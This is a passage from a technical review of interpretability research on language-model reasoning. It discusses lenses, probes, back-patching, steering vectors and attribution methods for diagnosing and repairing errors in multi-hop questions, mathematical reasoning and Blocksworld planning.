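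$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The model normally uses the matrix $W_U$ to convert its final activations into logits, which rank every token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to earlier layers, which assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. Averaging over many texts is meant to find concepts that the model could express in general, not only the word it is about to write.

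Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Given $(4 + 17) * 2 + 7$, Opus 4.5 immediately answered 49, and the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

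If the lens worked this well on Llama's bracket error, a developer could check whether the model had computed 21 before it wrote 98. This would show whether the model miscalculated or computed the right answer but wrote a different one. In one example, the lens revealed that a model had detected a bug in some code, but the paper does not measure how often the lens detects reasoning errors.

Using the lens to detect wrong steps would be difficult. It covers only concepts that are single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Replacing one small number with another often failed to change the answer as expected, perhaps because the model represents such numbers differently or computes with them elsewhere. The model also handles many routine tasks without using the representations that the lens reads. If a number does not appear in the lens's readings, that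 is therefore weak evidence that the model did not compute it.

Access is less of an obstacle than in many studies of commercial models, because the commentaries that Anthropic published from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, an improved version from October. The original lens gives equal weight to every position in the sample texts, including some whose gradients are mostly noise. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights, which mainly discard the groups with poor readings. It also changes how the gradients are calculated and filters out spurious words. In their tests, the new lens more reliably revealed the intermediate results that a model used, but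 they present the work as preliminary.

#### Recognising the operation

Knowing what kind of step the model is performing could also help detect wrong steps. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label passages of reasoning with eight operations, including recalling a formula, dividing a problem into parts and doing arithmetic. They then found a direction in activation space for each operation and tested how well it identified that operation in new passages. For Qwen3-8B, the average AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.85 for a classifier that used only the words and 0.72 for one that used only the position in the chain. The directions worked best in the middle layers, where the same word had different activations depending on the operation it was part of.

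These directions identify the operation much better than they reveal whether the model performed it correctly. In chains with wrong final answers, they identified the operation almost as well in passages with a factual error (AUROC 0.955) as in similar passages without one (0.971). In Llama's bracket error, the correct addition and the mistaken multiplication would both count as arithmetic, so these eight labels could not tell them apart.

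Jeong and colleagues' directions might make correctness probes more accurate, although they did not test them for detecting failures. CRV's results suggest that errors look different in different tasks, so a developer could train a separate probe for each operation, comparing calculations with other calculations, for example. GPT-5's labels matched the majority of human annotators in only 76% of the passages the annotators checked.

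### The shortage of labelled internal traces

Improving all these detectors requires data that existing collections mostly lack. To study how an error arises, researchers need the reasoning step together with a label for its correctness and the internal trace of the model that wrote it. PRM800K, a widely used set of human-labeled reasoning steps, contains only the text and labels. Running Llama on another model's reasoning would not supply the missing trace, just as Vicuna's attributions could not show why ChatGPT wrote its answers.

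The main problem is that researchers have to label each new model's own mistakes, and accurate models make few of them. Storing the traces is a smaller problem. One token of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers, or about 260 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so a chain of 4,200 tokens would take up about 1.1 gigabytes. Researchers can avoid storing this data for an open model by saving just the text and recomputing the activations when they need them.

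The labels are also hard to get right. For the Boolean and arithmetic expressions, Zhao and colleagues kept a label only when a larger Llama model and an automatic check agreed. The check had the model write out the remaining expression after each step and tested whether its value had changed. For word problems, they had to rely on the larger model alone. In a sample of about 700 steps from the expressions, human annotators agreed with each other 87.3% of the time and with the larger model 84.1% of the time. Because the data contain so few errors, these rates amount to only moderate agreement between people and fair agreement with the model. Most disputes concerned steps that followed an earlier mistake, so Zhao and colleagues discarded everything after the first error. This makes the labels clearer, but it removes the recoveries that are common in reasoning models.

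Labels based on continuations preserve these recoveries but need much more computation, and they measure whether the model can still succeed, not whether a sentence is true. With a dataset that has both kinds of label for the same steps, from several open reasoning models, researchers could test whether a detector identifies false statements, steps that reduce the model's chance of success, or only hard problems. Zhao and colleagues have released their labelled steps and transcoders, and Subhnil and colleagues have released their data, but the two datasets cover different models and define failure differently. Planning puzzles would be a good starting point for a shared dataset, because a plan checker can label the moves.

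## Correcting reasoning by changing internal activations

A developer who has located a fault in a model's activations can try to repair it by changing those activations while the model runs. Researchers first tried this on questions that require a model to combine two facts without writing a chain of thought. They could diagnose the model's failures on these questions fairly precisely.

To answer a two-hop question such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has to work out that the performer is John Lennon, called the bridge entity, and then that his spouse is Yoko Ono. Models often fail these questions even though they can answer each half separately.

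### Giving earlier layers a late result

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected such failures from six open models released in 2023 and 2024. They discarded questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as completing "The spouse of the performer is" with Yoko Ono. To find where each entity appeared, they copied activations into a second prompt that made the model describe what they represented. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", John Lennon usually appeared in the early layers at the word "Imagine", and Yoko Ono appeared in later layers at the final word "is".

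This suggested a reason for the failures. Each layer runs only once per token, and different layers store different knowledge. If the model identifies John Lennon too late, the layers that could have supplied his spouse may already have run. Biran and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call back-patching:

1. Run the model on the question and record the activations at "is" in a late layer, for example layer 20.
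2. Run the model on the same question again.
3. At "is" in an earlier layer, for example layer 8, replace the activations with the recorded ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run normally and read the answer.

The layers from 8 onwards now receive information that the model had only at layer 20, so the model has another chance to use it. In 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the word patched, patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

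That range is an upper limit, because Biran and colleagues counted a success if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, and the experiment didn't include a control that inserted unrelated activations as many times. All the answers that were originally correct stayed correct, but under the same generous rule, so a single fixed pair might still make some of them wrong. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching is not yet practical, and they expect chain-of-thought prompting to be far more effective for anyone who only wants better answers.

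The evidence that models fail because they resolve the bridge entity too late is also mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model was right and 11.9 when it was wrong. Three of the other models also resolved it later when they were wrong, but the remaining two resolved it slightly earlier. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that the early layers often fail to recall the second fact strongly enough, and that back-patching makes up for this. Both explanations predict that back-patching will help, so its success doesn't show which is right.

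### Making the repair permanent

Back-patching changes a single run of the model, whereas CREME, a method from *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), changes the model's weights. In one of the paper's examples, LLaMA-2-7B had to name the country of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective. It answered France, although Dupin's creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American.

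Li and colleagues first used activation patching to find the part of the model where a correction had the largest effect, which was the attention output in layers 18 and 19. They then ran the model on the two-hop question and on a direct question about Poe. With $k_*$ for the input to the attention output matrix $W$ in the first run, and $v_*$ for that matrix's output in the second, they looked for an edited matrix that satisfies

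$$\hat{W}^\top k_* = v_*$$

Many matrices satisfy this, so CREME chooses the one that least changes the outputs for a sample of Wikipedia text. The edited model answered that Dupin's creator was American. When asked where the creator died, it answered Baltimore, whereas the original model had answered Paris, although the edit had not used that question.

Across the test set, the share of edited questions on which LLaMA-2-7B preferred the correct answer to its original wrong one rose from 59.5% to 87.5%. For paraphrases, it rose from 35.7% to 52.9%. This measure is lenient, since the model scored well above zero before editing on questions it had originally failed. As a side effect, the edits raised the probability of the promoted answer on unrelated questions by 86% on average, though from only about 0.3%. Each edit also requires a second question that names the bridge entity, so someone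 must already know that entity, such as Poe.

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) looked for a general repair. It studied questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is" and found that Llama2-7B often answered with the bridge entity, Mozart's mother Maria, instead of his father Leopold. In these failures, the model retrieved some information about Leopold in its last layers, but the signal for Maria was stronger. This only partly fits the explanation that the model identifies the bridge entity too late.

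Their remedy is an extra attention unit that lets a low layer read from higher ones. With $h_{\text{low}}$ for the activations in the low layer and $h_{\text{high}}$ for those in higher layers, it adds

$$B = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(h_{\text{low}} W_q)(h_{\text{high}} W_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) h_{\text{high}} W_v W_o$$

to the low layer's input, where $d$ is the size of the vectors being compared. The model runs once to produce the high-layer activations and then again to use them. Back-patching needs a person to choose the layers and the position, whereas this unit learns from training examples where to look.

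Yu and colleagues trained only the new unit and left the rest of the model unchanged. On two-hop questions, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B rose from 11.5% to 47.8%, and three other models gained 30 to 34 points. However, the original models had no training on these tasks, and the main comparison doesn't include a model with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from reading the higher layers. It also doesn't show whether the unit affects unrelated tasks. The second run takes extra computation.

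These are early results from small models, and newer models are better at answering such questions without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. But the ability is still fragile in smaller models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that only its largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% on a two-hop task. In the same paper, adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models could combine an invented fact with a real one but not two invented facts.

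Some researchers have built the second chance into the architecture by running the same layers repeatedly. *DiscoLoop* (2026) trained a small model of this kind on artificial facts. Running the layers twice let it answer new two-hop questions, but its accuracy was far from perfect, especially for facts that had not appeared in any two-hop training question. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) applied patching to Ouro, a family of pretrained models with repeated layers, to study how later passes redirect the search for the second fact.

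A reasoning model can solve this more easily by writing "The performer is John Lennon" and continuing from there. Researchers have mostly tried to change how these models reason over many steps, not how they retrieve one fact.

### Steering backtracking and confidence

Steering vectors are the usual tool for this. The simplest way to find one is to collect passages $D_+$ in which the model shows a behaviour, such as backtracking, and comparison passages $D_-$. The vector is the difference between their average activations at some layer, and the researcher then adds a multiple of it while the model writes:

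$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} h(p), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Suppose activations had only two entries and averaged (2, 1) in passages with backtracking and (1, 3) in the others. Then $v$ would be (1, −2), and steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ would change (0.5, 4) to (1, 3). A negative $\alpha$ discourages backtracking.

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that is, trained to imitate its chains of thought. They derived the steering vectors from 500 chains in which GPT-4o had labelled passages by what the model was doing. On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors made the models backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples more often, and subtracting them made the models do so less often. The main results measured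 these behaviours and not the accuracy of the answers, so they show that the vectors can control how a model reasons, but not that they improve its reasoning.

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (November 2026), Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues studied what makes a model stop checking its answers. The three models they studied, each with 32 billion parameters, proposed an answer about eight times per reasoning chain on average, but about 87% of the chains contained only one distinct answer. Much of the backtracking therefore rechecked an answer without changing it.

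After each proposed answer, Cheng and colleagues had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They used the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings as a confidence vector. When they added this vector at the end of a proposed answer, the probability that the next word would begin a new round of doubt fell by 0.22 to 0.34, and when they subtracted it, that probability rose by 0.36 to 0.42.

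They also built a vector directly from the difference between final answers and answers that the model went on to question. This second vector controlled backtracking about as well as the confidence vector, but had little effect on the model's confidence ratings. When they translated both vectors into words, the confidence vector in one model matched "flawless" and "questionable", while the second vector matched words such as "However" and "But". The second vector may therefore act mainly on the words that introduce backtracking.

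When Cheng and colleagues steered every token after a proposed answer in the middle of a chain, adding confidence shortened the remaining text by 1,323 tokens on average, and subtracting confidence lengthened it by 2,511, with little change in accuracy. In real use, a developer doesn't know in advance where the proposed answers will be, so they also tried steering from the first token or after 5,000 tokens, with $\alpha = 0.1$. The table gives the average change over five benchmarks.

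| Model | From the start: accuracy | From the start: length | After a delay: accuracy | After a delay: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −2.3 points | −15.2% | −0.7 points | −7.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.4 points | −8.4% | +0.4 points | −3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −1.2 points | −20.0% | −0.7 points | −10.4% |

Too much confidence early in a chain may stop the model from reconsidering a bad approach. On the AIME 2026 competition problems, Olmo's accuracy was 80.8% without steering, 75.8% with steering from the start, and 79.2% with delayed steering. The distilled model was less accurate with delayed steering than with steering from the start, but AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of this size come from a few attempts.

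Adding text can have effects similar to steering. When Cheng and colleagues added a confident sentence after a proposed answer, the models ended their reasoning more often than when only the proposal's last token was steered. Steering was better at getting models to continue reasoning when they were about to stop. So a developer who wants a model to stop sooner should try adding a sentence before going on to extract a steering vector.

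### Making a base model reason

Steering has improved accuracy most in base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to reason. Early evidence suggested that they might already contain some of what a reasoning model uses. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) extracted a backtracking vector from a base model's activations. The vector caused backtracking in the corresponding reasoning model but not in the base model.

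In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) then tried choosing a vector for each token. They first trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the average activations of each sentence in a reasoning model's chains of thought. The autoencoder sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector to make the base model predict the token that the reasoning model would have written.

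In the combined system, the base model generates the text while the reasoning model processes the same text. The system intervenes only when the two models predict different next tokens. The sparse autoencoder then identifies the category from the reasoning model's activations, and the system adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. A small network sets the vector's strength.

Venhoff and colleagues measured the share of the performance gap that this recovered:

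$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{combined} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

The table shows accuracy on the MATH500 competition problems for three reasoning models built on the base model Qwen2.5-32B. The small differences in the base scores come from repeated grading.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Combined | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
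| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | imitation of another model | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

The average recovery was about 76% across three mathematics benchmarks and four models trained only by reinforcement learning, with steering on roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11% for distilled models, but their results match that figure only if QwQ-32B is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8%, and the two smallest recovered almost nothing.

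They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. Their controls support the claim about reinforcement learning. For two of the models trained this way, the full system recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. The claim about imitation is less certain because, as they acknowledge, their procedure may have failed to find good vectors for distilled models.

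The experiments also lack a control that puts a few worked examples in the base model's prompt, which might recover part of the gap with much less effort. The combined system has to run the reasoning model at every token to decide when to intervene, so it can't replace that model and is better understood as an experiment on what training adds. Its main lesson for correcting reasoning is that when to intervene and which vector to use matter as much as having a good vector.

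### Features for reasoning or for its typical words

Large sparse autoencoders seemed to offer more specific targets for steering, since each has thousands of features. Researchers looked for features that were more active on chains of thought than on other text, and several teams interpreted these as reasoning features. Amplifying some of them made models reason for longer. However, chains of thought contain many words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that only detects those words would pass the same test.

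*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model to show why this might happen. In the model, active features are penalized, so the best encoding reduces the activation in each direction by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.5, a cue such as "wait" with a strength of 2 in one direction keeps a strength of 1.5. If the content of the reasoning has the same total strength, measured as vector length, but is spread evenly over 100 directions, its strength in each is only 0.2, and all of it is lost.

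They then tested actual features in six open models, taking the 100 that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. First they inserted into web text a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature. In every combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active, even though the insertions added no reasoning to the text.

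For 248 of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what the feature detected, then tried to show that this wasn't reasoning. It wrote texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature didn't activate. All 248 features failed this test. One typical feature activated on openings such as "Let's break down", regardless of what followed.

The insertion test is strong evidence that many of these features respond to words. The second test is harder to interpret. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so even a feature that tracked reasoning fairly well might fail. Running the same procedure on features with an undisputed meaning would show how often good features pass. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread over many features, which tests of single features can't rule out.

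Their small steering experiment gives little reason to expect these features to improve accuracy. They amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time and at a single strength. Accuracy on AIME stayed at 26.7% for one feature and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% for the others. On graduate-level science questions, it fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Weaker amplification might have reduced accuracy less.

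A feature for "wait" could still be useful to a developer, since adding that word sometimes helps a model recover from a disruption. But if the feature works by making the word more likely, adding the word directly is simpler. Venhoff and colleagues instead used small autoencoders to classify whole sentences, then trained separate vectors to change the model's behavior. Those vectors improved accuracy, although the sentence categories might still partly reflect typical phrases.

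### From one repair to a whole chain

Steering works only within a narrow range of strengths. Cheng and colleagues got the largest effects with $\alpha = 1$ when they steered a single token. When they steered every token, large values produced broken text that usually ran to the length limit without an answer. For steering from the start, they used only $\alpha = 0.1$. The best layer also varies. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) recommends layers 16 to 24 of a 32-layer model for mathematics, while the backtracking vector from the base model worked best around layer 10 of 32. Developers therefore have to search for new settings for each model and behaviour.

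A vector may represent the same thing on a new task but affect accuracy differently. Cheng and colleagues extracted confidence vectors from five benchmarks and found them very similar within each model. Yet steering from the start raised the distilled model's accuracy on questions from many subjects by 2.3 points and lowered its accuracy on AIME by 2.5 points. More confidence probably helps when the model would otherwise abandon a correct answer and hurts when it still has to find an error.

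The same problem arises between two steps of one chain of reasoning. Switching off a multiplication feature repaired the bracket error in Llama's arithmetic because the next operation should have been an addition. The operation after that was a multiplication, so leaving the feature off could have caused a new error. Back-patching avoids this problem only because the model has to give just one short answer.

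To work across a long chain of reasoning, a correction method would need to detect when a step is going wrong, choose a change that suits the fault, and stop once the step is finished. Detecting the fault is probably the hardest part, since the probes that Subhnil and colleagues tested couldn't reliably find the step that ruins a solution. Venhoff and colleagues use a model that already reasons well to decide when to intervene, but no such model is available when the strongest model is the one making the mistakes. They cite *Steering When Necessary*, a 2025 method that comes closer to meeting these requirements. It uses probes to decide when to intervene and makes the model backtrack when they detect a deviation.

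Unnecessary corrections would also have to be nearly harmless. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and that each unnecessary correction ruins the solution 2% of the time. The risk per step is then only 0.1%, but over a chain of 144 sentences it adds up to

$$1 - 0.999^{144} \approx 13\%$$

A model that is already right 90% of the time would lose more correct solutions this way than the correction could save. The system would therefore have to check the text after each change and undo changes that don't help. But a system that can tell good steps from bad ones could also discard a bad step and have the model write it again. Changing the activations is worthwhile only if it fixes errors that the model would keep repeating or takes less computation than another attempt.

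## Why plans fail, studied with attribution and probes

A plan checker can find the move where a plan fails, but it can't show whether the model overlooked a rule, lost track of the blocks or forgot the goal. Xie and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how much each part of the prompt influenced the plan.

### Blanking out the rules and the goal

Their method, permutation feature importance, is a form of input attribution that can score whole parts of the prompt instead of single words. For a prompt $X$ and a plan with elements $y_1, \ldots, y_m$, the score of part $i$ for element $y_j$ is

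$$S_{i,j} = P(y_j \mid X, y_{<j}) - P(y_j \mid \hat{X}_i, y_{<j})$$

where $\hat{X}_i$ is the prompt with part $i$ altered and $y_{<j}$ is the plan so far. Suppose the move "unstack C from A" has a probability of 0.8 with the full prompt and 0.6 without the rules. The rules then score 0.2 for that move. A negative score means that the part made the move less likely.

Xie and colleagues applied this to open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. They divided each Blocksworld prompt into the definitions of the actions, the constraints (such as not picking up a block when the hand is full) and the question, which sets the goal. They then replaced one part at a time with an empty token in 200 puzzles.

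Xie and colleagues' other benchmark, TravelPlanner, asks for a multi-day itinerary that meets a traveller's request. A plan has to satisfy hard constraints stated in the request, such as a budget, and unstated commonsense rules, such as not inventing hotels. They used a version whose prompt already lists the available flights, hotels and restaurants, so the model doesn't have to search for them. To test how the constraints influenced the model's choices, they blanked out attributes of the items it had chosen, such as a hotel's price. If the price influenced the choice, blanking it should make that choice less probable. They also blanked out the question.

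The constraints scored below 25 for every model, on a scale where 100 means that one part of the prompt dominates the plan. The models also made little use of the rule that applied to each move. In Llama 3.1 70B, the rule for unstacking had a raw score of only 0.019. In travel planning, the same model's choices depended noticeably on cuisine but very little on other attributes.

As a check, they removed the constraints from the Blocksworld prompts and measured how many puzzles the models still solved. The last two rows are for models they had fine-tuned on correct plans.

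| Model | With constraints | Without constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.8% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 48.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2 7B, fine-tuned | 45.4% | 45.4% |

Qwen2 7B solved six more of the 500 puzzles without the rules than with them, and its attribution score for the rules was negative. Xie and colleagues suggest that the rules distracted the model, but the difference is small.

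Llama 3.1 70B lost three quarters of its successes when the constraints were removed, which fits poorly with the claim that constraints play a limited role. Their attribution score can still be low because it is averaged over the whole plan. Many words of a plan are predictable from the words before them, so the constraints hardly change their probability. A constraint may matter for only one move in six, but a single illegal move ruins the plan. An average attribution score can therefore badly understate how much a constraint matters for success.

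### Does the model lose sight of the goal?

On both benchmarks, the question's influence and the success rate fell as the plan got longer. Xie and colleagues conclude that models lose track of the goal over a long plan.

Longer plans would fail more often even if the model's focus on the goal never weakened. A model that gets each move right 95% of the time completes 81% of four-move plans but only 54% of twelve-move plans. The formula keeps the earlier moves in place when it removes the question, so the question can get a low score for a move even if it determined the whole plan. In the three-block puzzle, once the model has stacked B on C and picked up A, "stack A on B" is a likely next move even without the goal. Comparing scores at the same step in successful and failed plans of equal length would help separate these explanations.

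Another study of Blocksworld found no such fading, at least over short plans. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b and Vicuna-7B to fill in the colour of the block to move at each step. They combined attention weights with gradients to estimate where the information for each choice came from. The goal was a prominent source at all six steps, along with the most recent moves. They analysed only correct plans, so the result doesn't rule out that models fail when they neglect the goal.

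### Reminders in the prompt and fine-tuning

Xie and colleagues used their attribution scores to study two common remedies. One adds insights from earlier attempts to the prompt. For the attribution analysis, they used insights written by people, which in Blocksworld only repeated rules already in the prompt. Performance still improved, and the unstacking rule's score was ten times higher where it was repeated (0.195) than where it first appeared. Models used explicit rules more than vague advice such as "select cheap items", but they still didn't reliably apply each insight to the relevant moves. On TravelPlanner, the share of plans that met every requirement rose by only 2.2 percentage points on average.

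Fine-tuning on correct plans had a larger effect. Llama 3.1 8B went from solving almost no Blocksworld puzzles to solving nearly half, and GPT-4o's score on TravelPlanner rose from 7.8% to 25.0%. Fine-tuning also increased the question's influence on the plan, although in Blocksworld this influence still declined after the fourth step.

Xie and colleagues say that both remedies resemble shortcut learning, in which a model learns patterns that usually work instead of solving the specific problem. Their best evidence comes from TravelPlanner, which has commonsense rules that are the same for every trip and hard constraints that change with each request. Fine-tuning raised the share of plans that met all the commonsense rules by 23.7 points on average, but raised the share that met all the hard constraints by only 2.2 points. Putting insights in the prompt raised these shares by 4.4 and 2.3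 points, so the evidence that it produces shortcuts is much weaker.

The fine-tuning result may be due more to the training data than to fine-tuning itself. The models were trained on only 45 example trips, which are enough to show that an itinerary shouldn't contain invented hotels but cover few combinations of budgets and preferences.

Combining the two remedies worked less well than fine-tuning alone. Adding the insights to the prompt of the fine-tuned Llama model reduced its Blocksworld score from 48.4% to 36.8%, and Qwen2 7B fell from 45.4% to 43.0%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the insights disrupted rules the models had already learned. A simpler possibility is that the models performed badly on the new prompt format because they had been fine-tuned on prompts without insights. Either way, insights that help a model before fine-tuning may not help it afterward.

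### What a low score can mean

A low attribution score is unreliable as a diagnosis because it can mean either that a model ignores a rule or that it has already learned it, and these call for opposite responses. The fine-tuned models' scores for the constraints were close to zero or negative, and removing the constraints reduced their performance little or not at all, yet they planned far better than the original models of the same size. They had apparently learned the rules and no longer needed them in the prompt.

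Changing a rule would distinguish the two cases. For example, the prompt could add that no block may rest on B. A model that only recalls the usual Blocksworld rules would break the new one, while a model that follows the rules in its prompt would look for another plan or report that the goal is impossible.

Blanking out text also produces unnatural prompts, as other deletion methods do. A model might avoid a hotel with no price, for example, only because it can't check the budget. Permutation importance originally shuffled a feature's values between examples, which keeps each value realistic. Xie and colleagues could have done something similar by giving a puzzle the goal of another puzzle, or by raising the chosen hotel's price above the traveller's budget. The second change has a clear correct response, since a model that keeps track of the budget should choose a different hotel.

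### Looking for the blocks inside the model

Attribution relates the prompt to the plan without showing what happens inside the model. Researchers can test whether the model loses track of the blocks by training probes to read the blocks' positions from its activations.

Men and colleagues tested a probe on 400 six-step plans that their models had completed correctly. For each coloured block, the probe predicted what was above and below it. Its predictions became less accurate as the plan went on, which suggests that the models had difficulty keeping track of the blocks. But all these plans were correct, so poorer tracking can't by itself explain failure. Perhaps the models needed only a few of the positions, or stored the rest in a form the probe couldn't read.

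Probes were also trained to predict the model's future choices. From activations at the first step, the best probe correctly predicted the block for the sixth step 51% of the time, with six colours to choose from. Accuracy was higher for nearer steps. This may be a sign of planning that the model doesn't write down, but the activations could also contain this information without the model using it.

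To test for influence, Men and colleagues blocked attention to the colours in all earlier moves, then restored it one move at a time. In Vicuna-7B, restoring the second move raised the probability of the correct sixth choice by 0.24. They take this as proof that the model looks ahead. However, the second move also contains information about where a block is now, which the model would need even if it considered only its next move.

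### Activations that separate legal from illegal moves

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, tested more directly whether a model that can plan can also identify legal moves. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on Blocksworld puzzles with three to five blocks and on a simple delivery problem, Logistics. They used three kinds of training plan: near-optimal plans from a conventional planner, random sequences of legal moves, and random sequences that never returned to an earlier state. Models trained on each kind solved nearly all new problems of the same size.

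To test what the models knew, they:

1. had the model write a plan and stopped it at a random point
2. listed every possible next move, legal and illegal
3. added each of these moves to the unfinished plan in turn and ran the model on the result
4. recorded the activations and the average log-probability of the added move's tokens.

They then trained a linear probe to tell legal moves from illegal ones. Because more than 90% of the possible moves were illegal, they measured the probe by its F1 score, which combines precision $P$ with recall $R$ (the share of legal moves that the probe finds):

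$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

From the middle layers onwards, the F1 score was close to its maximum of 1 for every kind of training data. Other probes tested for individual facts about the state. They detected perfectly whether the hand was empty but were poor at detecting which block was on which, possibly because few of those statements are true at any one time.

The models' output probabilities were much worse at separating legal moves from illegal ones. The table shows how often every legal move was more probable than every illegal one.

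| Training plans | Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 80% | 82% |
| Random legal moves, no return to an earlier state | 36% | 33% |
| Near-optimal plans | 9% | 4% |

Emami and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that language models "know more than they say". But low probabilities for legal moves aren't necessarily a fault. After unstacking C from A, putting C back is legal but pointless, so a good planner should give it almost no probability. The models trained on near-optimal plans had learned to find good moves and solved almost every problem despite their scores of 9% and 4%.

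The gap matters more when the model starts to make illegal moves. Emami and colleagues tested the same models on Blocksworld puzzles with six to ten blocks, more than any puzzle in the training data had. The probes still separated legal from illegal moves well, but the plans got much worse.

| Training plans | 6 blocks: reached goal | 6 blocks: all moves legal | 10 blocks: reached goal | 10 blocks: all moves legal |
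|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 0% | 72% | 0% | 58% |
| Random, no return to an earlier state | 53% | 53% | 0% | 4% |
| Near-optimal plans | 59% | 64% | 6% | 10% |

### What this implies for repair

If a model writes a move that a probe on its activations classifies as illegal, the repair should make the model use the information already encoded in those activations. One way would be to run the probe on each proposed move and ask the model for another if the probe classifies it as illegal. Another would be to train the model to assign lower probability to such moves.

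How much this could achieve depends on why the plans fail. With ten blocks, 90% of the plans from the models trained on near-optimal plans contained an illegal move, so rejecting such moves could help. It would do little for the models trained on random moves, because more than half of their plans were legal but none reached the goal. These models can produce legal moves but lack a way to choose among them, and fixing that calls for different training data.

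Even the favourable case calls for caution. Emami and colleagues acknowledge that they found no causal link between what the probe reads and what the model chooses. They analysed only points in valid plans, so the probe may be less reliable after a mistake. The probe also reads the activations after the model has processed the proposed move, so it may detect an illegal move only once the model has written it.

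In Blocksworld, an ordinary plan checker can reject illegal moves without making mistakes. A probe would be more useful in tasks where nobody has written the rules formally, but the labels to train it would also be harder to obtain there. A sensible experiment would compare the probe, a plan checker and random choice as ways to reject moves in the six-to-ten-block puzzles. The checker would show the most that rejecting illegal moves could achieve, and random rejection would show how much of any improvement comes from trying again.

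### Where planning scores stand in 2026

The models that Xie and colleagues studied were weak planners by current standards. Even o1, then OpenAI's most capable reasoning model, scored 15.6% on TravelPlanner in 2024.

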